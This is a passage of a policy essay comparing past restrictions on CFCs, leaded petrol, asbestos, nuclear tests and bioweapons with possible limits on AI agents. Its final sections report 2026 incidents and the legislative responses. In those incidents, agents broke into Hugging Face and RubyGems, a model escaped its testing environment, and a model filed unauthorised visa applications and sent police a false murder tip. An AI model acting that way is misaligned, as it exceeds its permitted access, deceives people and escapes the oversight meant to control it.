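A 10 per cent increase in the strictness of the rules was associated with a 40 per cent increase in the chance that a refinery would install the equipment. Kerr and Newell conclude that the rules explain almost all of the equipment's spread. Its price fell by about 30 per cent over the same period. They estimate that a 10 per cent fall in price was associated with 23 per cent more adoption, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect may have been zero. This is only weak evidence that price didn't matter, because all refineries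 faced the same price in a given year, which made its effect hard to measure.

The history of leaded petrol was therefore much like that of CFCs. A substitute existed, but few companies pursued it until a rule gave them a reason to. Companies that had invested in it then had less to lose from a stricter rule, and some stood to gain.

### A ban on asbestos that came too early

EPA tried to go faster with asbestos, a mineral fibre that resists heat and causes lung cancer. In 1989, it issued a rule that would have phased out almost all asbestos products by 1997. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down most of the rule.

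The law at the time required EPA to choose the least burdensome rule that would give adequate protection. The judges found that EPA had not properly considered anything short of a ban. They also objected to the cost. EPA itself estimated that banning asbestos pipes, shingles and roof coatings would cost $200 million to $300 million and save about seven lives over 13 years. The judges also faulted EPA for not examining whether the substitutes were dangerous too, and whether cars with asbestos-free brakes would stop as safely.

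The court in effect applied the cost-driven model's decision rule, because Congress had written a version of it into the law. EPA had expected companies to find substitutes once a deadline approached, as they were then doing for CFCs. But the Montreal Protocol began with a cut that the industry thought it could manage, while the asbestos rule went almost directly to a ban.

Americans largely stopped using asbestos without a ban. They used about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 and only a few hundred tonnes a year by the early 2020s. Lawsuits were a major reason. Thousands of sick workers sued, and the largest manufacturer filed for bankruptcy in 1982. The litigation made asbestos expensive to sell, which encouraged companies and their customers to find alternatives.

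In 2016, Congress removed the requirement that EPA choose the least burdensome rule. EPA issued a new ban in 2024, limited to chrysotile, the one kind of raw asbestos that companies still imported. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the ban covers the few remaining uses, including filters for making chlorine, gaskets in chemical plants, and some brakes. Some chlorine plants have up to 12 years to convert.

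Industry groups sued because they thought the chrysotile asbestos ban went too far, and health groups and unions sued because they thought it didn't go far enough. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the EPA, under President Trump, dropped a plan to rewrite the rule. In May 2026, the chemical company Olin left the industry's lawsuit, according to ADAO (2026), a campaign group that is also a party to the case. Bloomberg Law's *Chemical Industry Coalition Drops One Claim in Asbestos Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the remaining companies dropped one of their three arguments because the affected businesses were already complying with the requirement it concerned.

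The Fifth Circuit, which had rejected the first ban, heard the case on 1 June 2026. *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court* (Borst, 2026) reports that the three judges questioned only whether the groups had the right to sue, and that they seemed ready to side with EPA. The ban was still in force then.

Asbestos is the clearest example of substitutes coming before a ban, and it also shows the disadvantage of waiting for them. Asbestos diseases usually appear decades after people breathe in the fibres, so no single event forced a decision. In 2024, the EPA still linked asbestos to more than 40,000 American deaths a year.

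### Partial substitutes, and why agents are harder to replace

Few of these substitutes covered every use of the hazardous product when the restrictions began. Pump sprays could replace CFCs in deodorant but not in refrigerators, and EPA banned CFCs in most sprays nine years before governments agreed to limit them in refrigerators. A partial substitute may therefore be enough for a first restriction, if legislators restrict only the uses it covers or give companies time to deal with the rest. But a substitute doesn't lead to a restriction by itself, since DuPont had promising alternatives to CFCs by the late 1970s and put them aside.

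The ozone treaty also made exceptions for some users who had no good substitute. In 1992, governments added methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to kill pests in soil, to the treaty. Rich countries were supposed to stop most uses by 2005, but American strawberry growers said the alternatives did not work well enough. In 2005, the United States got permission to use more than a third as much as it had in 1991, and Californian strawberry growers kept receiving exemptions until 2016. Legislators who limited AI agents would probably face similar requests from any industry that could show it had no alternative.

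Restricting agents one use at a time would be harder. An inspector can tell a spray can from a refrigerator, but the same agent may order stock in the morning and write software in the afternoon. A non-agentic system that checks bank transfers doesn't help a company that needs software. A regulator could instead limit particular actions, for instance by requiring banks to refuse any large transfer that a person hasn't approved. That would work better for payments, which already go through a few regulated businesses, than for research or programming, which anyone can do on a rented computer.

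CFCs were a tiny part of the price of a refrigerator, so the cost of an expensive replacement was easy to absorb. But a business often uses an agent to save the wages of the person who would otherwise do the work, and it would lose most of those savings if the non-agentic alternative needed that person back. On the other hand, changing software doesn't require a new chemical plant, so some companies might switch much faster than refrigerator manufacturers did.

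The biggest difference between agents and CFCs may be that agents are still improving. A replacement for CFCs had to keep food as cold in 1995 as CFCs had in 1985. Suppose agents are worth 100 to a country today and a non-agentic system could provide 80 of that, so the country would lose 20 by giving up agents. Two years later the non-agentic system provides 130, but agents are worth 200. The loss has risen from 20 to 70, even though the substitute has improved by more than 60 per cent. An early restriction could change this by directing more research towards the substitute, as seems to have happened after the Montreal Protocol. But legislators would have to adopt it while the benefits of agents were growing quickly and the harm was still uncertain, whereas DuPont gave up a product that was barely making money.

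## Rivalry between states as a cause of restraint and a cost of it

A government that limits its own AI agents may worry that a rival's agents will break into its networks or help the rival's companies overtake its own, so rivalry raises the cost of restraint. A country that gave up CFCs had little to fear from one that kept them, because cheaper refrigerators gave no military advantage. But rivalry can also lead to restraint, since a sudden change in relations after a war scare or a successful summit can open a policy window, just as an accident can.

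### Two countries that would both prefer limits

Suppose limits on agents would cost each of two rival countries 4 in lost business. If both adopt the limits, each avoids a danger it values at 6, so each comes out 2 ahead. If only one adopts them, the danger falls by half as much, which is worth 3 to each country. The country that adopts them also loses another 8 to its rival, which pulls ahead. It ends up 9 worse off than with no limits, while the rival is 11 better off.

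Each government would therefore want limits only if the other had them too. Promises aren't enough, because if one country keeps its promise, the other gains 2 by keeping its own and 11 by breaking it.

Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability p, early enough that it gains nothing, and both countries then drop the limits. Cheating is then worth 11 × (1 − p) on average, which is less than 2 if p is above 9/11, or about 82 per cent. With inspectors that good, each country does best to keep the limits as long as it expects the other to. A country also loses less, on average, if it complies and the other cheats. If inspectors catch nine cheats in ten, that expected loss falls from 9 to 0.9.

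A scare and a substitute change these numbers in different ways:

| | Gain if both hold back | Gain from holding back alone | Gain from undetected cheating | Detection rate that deters cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | −9 | 11 | Above 82% |
| A scare doubles the value of avoiding the danger | 8 | −6 | 14 | Above 43% |
| A substitute cuts lost business from 4 to 1 | 5 | −6 | 11 | Above 55% |
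| The substitute also cuts the rival's lead from 8 to 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | None needed |

A scare makes an agreement to limit agents more attractive to the two countries and allows it to work with weaker inspection, but neither country will limit agents alone. A substitute for agents that helps only businesses has much the same effect. If the substitute is also nearly as good as agents at whatever the countries compete over, each will limit agents regardless of what the other does.

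Better diplomatic relations might help by persuading governments to let inspectors in. But real governments can only guess at p, and catching a cheat after it has built a large lead would do little good.

### The test ban that left underground tests alone

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose 23 crew members fell ill. One of them died that September. Within weeks of the test, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. Tens of millions of Japanese people signed petitions against nuclear weapons.

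A treaty took another nine years. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union informally stopped testing while they negotiated, but the Soviet Union started again in 1961.

The main obstacle was verification. An open-air test spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect from far away, but seismologists could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would allow at most three.

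In October 1962, the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. The crisis had nothing to do with fallout from nuclear tests, but it made Khrushchev and President John F. Kennedy more willing to reach an agreement. In July 1963 their negotiators left underground tests out of the talks, and in less than two weeks they finished a treaty that banned tests everywhere else.

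The Partial Test Ban did little to hinder the signatories' weapons programmes, because their designers could keep testing underground. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out well over half of their nuclear tests after signing it. France and China did not sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

The Castle Bravo test of 1954 explains why the public wanted a ban, but the Partial Test Ban Treaty came nine years later, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that restrictions come soon after a crisis. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 fits that claim much better. Neither event explains why the treaty banned only some tests. Governments banned the ones that they could detect from a distance and had a substitute for. So the treaty greatly reduced the fallout that had frightened people in 1954, but the arms race they feared in 1962 continued.

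An agent running in an army's own data centre is hard to detect, like an underground nuclear test, because from outside it looks like any other computing. Agents that companies sell to the public are easier to observe. Two rival states might therefore agree to limit commercial agents and leave military ones alone, even if the military ones worried them more.

### Why the United States gave up biological weapons

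In November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, whether or not other countries did the same. The announcement followed two alarming accidents. In March 1968, thousands of sheep died in Utah near an army testing ground. In July 1969, a leak at an American base on Okinawa, in Japan, made about two dozen people ill.

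Both accidents involved nerve agents, so the public was alarmed about chemical weapons, but the government gave up biological weapons. Nixon promised only that the United States would not be the first to use lethal chemical weapons, and the country kept a large stockpile of them for decades.

Cost explains the difference. Biological weapons take days to make anyone ill, depend on the weather and may spread to the attacker's own side, so American commanders had few plans for using them. Nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. Rivalry was also a reason for restraint in this case, because Nixon's advisers saw that biological weapons could give poorer countries a cheap way to threaten the United States, which therefore had an interest in discouraging everyone from developing them.

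The accidents still mattered, because they put chemical and biological weapons on the agenda together and led Congress to ask what the programmes were for. Without them, the biological programme might have lasted for years because nobody senior was paying attention to it. This case is close to the combined model.

A treaty banning biological weapons opened for signature in 1972 with no system of inspection. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992.

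The United States kept to its decision even though American officials suspected the Soviet Union of cheating. It could do this because it had nuclear weapons, so the Soviet programme gave the Soviet Union little advantage. A country that gave up AI agents would be in the same position only if something else protected it equally well. Otherwise it would need a way to check that its rivals had given them up too.

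### Technologies that countries left unbuilt

The test ban and the biological weapons treaty may be famous because they are unusual. The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas looked for less familiar cases in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on Verfassungsblog. He writes that governments abandoned nuclear-powered aircraft, weapons that would have scattered radioactive dust, and a plan by the physicist Edward Teller for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

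Maas argues that such cases are easy to overlook because cancelled projects are much less well known than the weapons that countries built. People who do hear of one tend to assume that it could never have worked and that governments would otherwise have raced to build it.

Some governments stopped because they thought a technology would cost too much or duplicate one they already had, and others stopped because of political infighting. Maas thinks concern about risks, treaties or public opinion was decisive in a few cases. His longlist had about 160 candidates, but he cautioned that many needed much more analysis.

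The essay is good evidence that countries don't always build a weapon just because they can. It can't show how often they hold back, because Maas looked specifically for examples of restraint. Some of his examples also look like ordinary commercial decisions. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to a view that petrol cars were more masculine and better for touring, but the limits of batteries at the time must have been a large part of the reason.

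Nuclear weapons programmes are more useful evidence, because historians have tried to list all of them. Maas counts between 31 and 38 that governments undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. Several of these governments had a substitute for their own nuclear weapons. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, gave up their programmes under American pressure while relying on the United States for protection. An alliance might likewise make restraint on agents easier for a country that trusted an ally to defend its networks, but the United States and China have no stronger ally to rely on.

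Maas does not expect restraint to be easy for AI. The abandoned technologies often needed years of development before they would be useful, and a single institution usually controlled the work. In contrast, many AI companies are competing, and they can sell each new model as they go. Those differences seem even greater for agents in 2026 than for AI when he wrote.

### An order that Trump delayed

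In 2026, President Trump delayed an executive order that would have set up a voluntary reporting system for releases of advanced AI. He said he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. A few weeks later, the White House issued a slimmer order that ruled out mandatory licensing.

Voluntary reporting is weaker than anything on the ladder of rules. If it threatened the American lead, almost any rule would, and even the mildest restraint would be too burdensome. China seems more likely to have been a convenient argument, since a company that dislikes a rule can always point to a foreign rival, however small the rule's burden.

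Trump has also described his position in terms of cost. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him after a November summit as open to "reasonable" regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". In the cost-driven model, he has named a C that would be too high, but the remark doesn't show which of the many lower values he would accept.

### What the United States and China have agreed

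While Trump was citing competition with China as a reason to avoid rules, he was also discussing AI safety with its president, Xi Jinping. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start a dialogue on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* describes concern at the time about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because hackers might exploit it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments wanted to keep such models away from non-state actors.

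In September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, confirms the channel and a further round of the two countries' AI dialogue in November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* dates that round to 27 November.

The two leaders agreed on the dialogue two months before the July attack on Hugging Face, so the attack cannot have caused it, though it may have helped to produce the incident channel. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would convince the other that an attack by runaway agents was not deliberate. A channel would be useful for this even if neither country limited its agents.

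Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is not clear which incidents would count. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests one likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. He adds that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to tell each other. The channel is a weaker version of the binding duty to warn, which governments accepted after Chernobyl.

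Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A binding version of this agreement would limit autonomous operation, which is high on the ladder of restrictions.

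But the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called more generally for AI to stay under human control. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance.

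Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with competition between the two countries. Under the cost-driven model, rivals would agree first on limits that neither expects to lose from. Few generals want a machine to start a major attack without their approval, and the word "major" leaves room for smaller attacks. In September the Pentagon had announced plans for a new command to expand its use of AI and drones, which the understanding does not seem to prevent.

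Diplomacy could still lead to more restraint. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more freedom to talk. If so, the cost of restraint depends partly on how far ahead a leader believes his country is. But Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

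### A spying scandal and three bills that were ready

The same rivalry has brought the United States closer to passing strict limits on the chips that run AI. On 29 October 2026, the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. US authorities were already investigating whether Megaspeed had helped smuggle Nvidia chips to China. Lau and colleagues recount that Huang admitted to an affair with her, resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board. Huang says he never believed she was a spy, China calls the allegation unfounded, and Megaspeed says it obeys the law.

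Members of Congress immediately called for three bills to go into the annual defence bill. The Chip Security Act targets smuggling, the AI Overwatch Act gives Congress more control over exports of advanced chips, and the Match Act presses US allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. The Senate's version of the defence bill already contained all three, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

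The curbs could still have been dropped in negotiations with the House of Representatives. In 2025, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from the final defence bill. The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* reports that this time, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed gave it on 3 December. The defence bill itself still had to pass.

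The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* notes that Huang conceded under oath on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had reached China, after two years in which advocates of tighter controls had kept losing the argument. These events fit Kingdon's theory of policy windows well, since the bills were ready when the scandal drew attention to the problem. The scandal also helped the bills by discrediting their most effective opponent, which is different from frightening the public.

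However, Democrats, who had campaigned partly against the AI industry, won both houses of Congress five days after the first report. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* credits both events with giving the bills new momentum. They came so close together that nobody can say whether either alone would have been enough.

The cost to Nvidia had also fallen. By November the company had stopped selling its H200 chips to China and was telling investors to expect no revenue there. A restriction is easier to pass when the company has already stopped making the sales. ASML, which makes chipmaking equipment, expected about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China, but because it is Dutch, much of any loss would fall on people who don't vote in American elections.

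Critics say the greater harm will come later, because keeping Nvidia out of China gives the Chinese chipmaker Huawei a protected market in which to improve. Both sides of the debate over chips therefore use rivalry as an argument. The scandal made one side easier to believe but did not settle which was right.

Chip controls limit who can buy or rent certain hardware. They don't restrict AI agents, because an American company can run as many agents on that hardware as before. A Chinese company building a non-agentic system would need advanced chips too, so the controls would give it no advantage over one building agents.

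Chip controls could affect later negotiations over agents. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking for advanced processors, and a government that wanted to verify limits on agents would first need to know where the chips were. But China is developing its own chips, and the harder it is for China to buy American ones, the more of its computing will run on hardware the United States cannot track.

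## What the AI agent incidents of 2026 have led to

AI agents caused enough trouble in 2026 to test both explanations. Under the crisis-driven model, the incidents should lead to restrictions within a year or two. Under the cost-driven model, they should lead mostly to alarm and lighter rules, since there is little sign that agents became easier to give up during the year.

### What the agents did

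In May, an attack forced RubyGems, a registry where programmers share software, to temporarily stop accepting new users. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, says independent researchers later traced the attack to OpenAI's agents. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. The law firm also lists an attack on an Australian government website that held health information, and reported attempts on the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Models from Anthropic and Google got into other companies' systems during tests.

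The incidents disclosed by early November had caused no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion, according to another law firm's summary, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The limited harm made them warning shots, but many were poor focusing events because the public learned of them weeks or months later. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that some of the targets never noticed.

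The table lists the main American responses, including two from June that came before the Hugging Face breach.

| Date (2026) | Trigger | Response | Rung on the ladder | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early June | Fear that hackers would exploit new models | Executive order on government review before release | Below the ladder | No, and it rules out mandatory licensing |
| 12 June | National security concerns | Export controls on two Anthropic models | Close to approval before release | Yes, until 30 June |
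| 23 July | Hugging Face breach | AI Kill Switch Act | Power to order a shutdown | Not law |
| Late July | A June draft, then the breach | FRONTIER Act | Reporting, audits and a power to halt models | Not law |
| July to November | Incidents and warnings | Pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic | None | No |
| 29 September | Incidents and calls to slow down | White House accord with six companies | Outside audit | No |
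| 1 October | Hacking by agents | AI Agent Accountability Act | Liability, which is not on the ladder | Not law |
| 9 October | Visa applications and a false police tip | White House demand for incident reports | Incident reporting | Officials say so, but named no penalties |
| 19 November to 4 December | Incidents, warnings and the elections | SAFE AI, MONITOR and revised FRONTIER proposals | Audits up to limits on autonomous operation | Not law |
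| 3 December | The September accord | 31 December deadline for hiring auditors | Outside audit | No |

Only the export controls stopped a company from offering a model that it wanted to offer.

### Washington before the breach

At the start of the year, the White House opposed even the mildest kind of restriction. A Republican legislator in Utah had proposed that large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February the administration wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill had passed a House committee with no votes against it, but it died in the Senate.

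The administration seems to have changed its position because of what models could do, before any agent had done much harm. In June, amid concern over Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had withheld, President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models before their release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the order as an apparent reaction to the cybersecurity risks of such models. The order was a slimmer version of one he had delayed, and it ruled out mandatory licensing.

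Within days, the administration took the much stricter step of placing export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic cut off access to both models on 12 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Critics said the controls were effectively a licensing system, Axios reported. The research firm Gartner said no government had ever blocked an AI model that customers were already using.

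The controls came a month before the Hugging Face breach, so it cannot explain them. The cost-driven model explains them a little better. Losing its two best models was expensive for Anthropic, but the officials who imposed the controls bore little of that cost, and the Pentagon had already banned the company in February. The cost to the United States became clearer in the days after the controls were imposed. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode as a reason not to rely on a single supplier, and some other governments began to doubt that they could depend on American AI. The administration backed down in less than three weeks, though it isn't clear that these complaints persuaded it to.

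Congress was also working on AI before the breach. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft law on advanced AI that would have overridden certain state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft was already a compromise, because the Senate had voted 99 to 1 a year earlier to drop a ten-year freeze on state AI laws.

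On 29 June, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, released the first draft federal law specifically about AI agents. It would have expanded agents' access by letting consumers use agents of their choice on any online platform with at least 50 million American customers. For example, someone could have shopped on Amazon with an independent agent instead of Amazon's own. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, explains that the agents would have had a legal duty to act in their users' interests.

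### Two bills in one week

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. Two days later, Ted Lieu and a Republican colleague, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Besides the shutdown power described earlier, the bill would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was still in committee in late November, though Lieu hoped it would pass before the new Congress met in January.

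The bill might not have applied to the breach that prompted it. It excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Two days is very little time to write a bill, so its drafters may have begun with a different danger in mind. Similarly, the thalidomide crisis helped to pass the 1962 drug law, which was mostly about other things.

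Obernolte and Trahan turned their June draft into the FRONTIER Act. When they introduced it, Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican supporter, pointed out that an advanced AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment "just this week", according to a press release from the Office of Rep. Trahan. The escape gave her a good argument for the bill but cannot have inspired it, because the draft was written earlier. Scott Peters, another supporter, credited advice from researchers and advocates on that draft, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte.

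The bill would require the largest developers to report incidents and submit to outside audits, and would let the government halt dangerous models. In return, states could not add their own obligations on the same subjects. This lowers the bill's cost to industry, because a company that expects fifty different sets of rules may prefer one federal set, even a fairly strict one.

These events fit Kingdon's account of policy windows up to the point where Congress has to vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. Two days earlier, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressing their leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. Congress then left for the election campaign.

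### Pauses the companies chose

Companies acted sooner than legislators, as Hubinger and Shah had predicted. OpenAI slowed its development after the breach and held back a model that did not meet its safety standards. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Amodei as saying that the delay was at least six weeks and that Anthropic used it to improve security and alignment.

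These pauses cost the companies revenue. A company that earned $1 billion a week from its newest models, and expected the next one to add 10%, would give up about $600 million by releasing it six weeks late. The cost-driven model would not easily explain a company that did this repeatedly while its rivals pulled ahead. But OpenAI and Anthropic paused in the same few months, so neither risked falling as far behind as it would have by pausing alone.

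A company can also use a pause to argue against restrictions. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI over the incidents under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws. In its defence, OpenAI points to its slowdown, the model it held back and the technical report it published. The pauses by self-driving car companies suggested that quick voluntary action could make a law seem unnecessary, and OpenAI is making a similar argument in court.

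### From self-policing to "not optional"

The White House changed its policy very little in the weeks after the breach. In early August, officials presented companies with a framework for examining new models before release. They had let the companies propose changes to a draft, but did not let anyone at the meeting photograph the final version. Axios' *Scoop* reports that the framework contained no process for telling the public about incidents and did not define which models it covered. One source said the government in effect trusted companies to know which models were covered.

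Pressure for firmer measures grew in September. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a broad coalition, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, told Senate leaders that the summer's incidents required binding standards. Amodei published his essay on slowing down that month.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor, and put a board committee in charge of these measures. The accord carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government appoints no common auditor and sets no testing method. The companies themselves will meet to develop the standards.

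Trump called the accord morally binding. At a Senate hearing the next day, Blumenthal replied that companies could simply stop being "morally bound" (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). The accord probably placed little burden on the signatories. Anthropic, for example, had promised to let in independent evaluators before it signed.

Then Anthropic told the government that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department during testing, one in May and the rest in August. An Anthropic model had also sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder. The State Department processed none of the applications and said nobody had broken into its systems.

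On 9 October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders said in a statement (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). They did not say what would happen to a company that refused. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the directive as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

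The failure to process twenty visa applications did far less harm than the break-in at Hugging Face, but it led to a firmer response from the White House. One reason may be that the government was a target this time. Officials had also seen similar incidents over the summer, and the elections were 25 days away. As with Deepwater Horizon and the *Exxon Valdez*, the size of the harm was a poor predictor of the government's response.

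The demand is also on the lowest rung of the ladder, and without a penalty it may not achieve much. Suppose reporting an incident would lose a company $50 million in business, and there is a 30 per cent chance that someone else will reveal it 100 days later. Staying silent would cost $15 million on average, which is less than reporting. Lieu's bill allows fines of up to $2 million a day. If the full fine applied to late reports, exposure would cost the company $200 million in fines on top of the lost business. Silence would then cost $75 million on average, so the company would do better to report.

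The administration has since added dates to the accord. After meeting with the six companies on 3 December, it said they would hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by 31 January as well. The deadlines make it easier to check whether a company has kept its promises, but a company can still break them without paying a fine.

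### Liability for what agents do

Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed a stronger incentive in the AI Agent Accountability Act, which they introduced on 1 October, the day after the Senate hearing (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The bill had not become law by 9 November.

Existing hacking law generally requires that someone meant to break in, or at least knew about it. A company whose agent breaks into a server while trying to finish a task can say that it did not intend the break-in. Under a bill introduced by Hawley and Murphy, anyone who knowingly runs an agent would be liable if the agent recklessly caused hacking damage. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* explains that developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they had reason to know that an agent could hack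 but did not take reasonable precautions. Federal and state attorneys general could ask a court to stop them.

This response best fits the crisis-driven model's prediction that rules will come first where the harm occurred. Three months after Warner proposed giving agents wider access to websites, two senators wanted to send executives to prison for what agents did on websites. The comparison is rough because different senators wrote the two bills, but no senator would have had much reason to write the second bill before July.

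Companies facing liability may still build and run any agent they like, so liability is not a restriction. But it would make the riskiest agents more expensive, and a company could avoid the new liability by using a system that takes no actions. Businesses that use agents could pay much of the cost. Dickinson Wright notes that one major provider's updated terms make customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

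A court could impose a restriction sooner than Congress. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a judge to bar the company from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. If he won, one company would face a strict limit under existing laws, much as Rite Aid did over facial recognition.

### Europe's unused powers

The European Union had binding rules for advanced models before most of these incidents became public. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control, and to report serious incidents. Since August, the EU's AI Office has also been able to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the European market. These powers allow stronger restrictions than anything the US federal government has adopted. European legislators approved them two years before agents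 attacked Hugging Face.

Asked about Amodei's proposals in September, a European Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place". Joana Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that some lawyers were less sure. The EU's AI Act regulates products, so many of its duties apply only once a company places a model on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told her there was no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to a model that is still in testing. Yet several of the worst incidents happened during tests. Lieu's bill has much the same gap for models in testing.

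The European Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report about the RubyGems incident in May. By late September the Commission had sent companies formal requests for information, but Brando Benifei, who negotiated the AI Act for the European Parliament, said the AI Office needed more political backing, money and expertise. One researcher suggested that regulators could cut off a model's internet access until its developer had fixed a safety problem. This would limit what agents could do and might not require a new law.

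Separately, the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against attacks that use AI. Defending against other people's agents is much less of a burden for the banks than giving up their own would be.

The European case fits poorly with the simple form of the crisis-driven model. The EU adopted strong powers before the crisis, and in the months after it the Commission saw no need for more. A regulator that can already act may have less reason to ask for new laws, but the Commission had not yet used its strongest powers either.

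### What the elections changed

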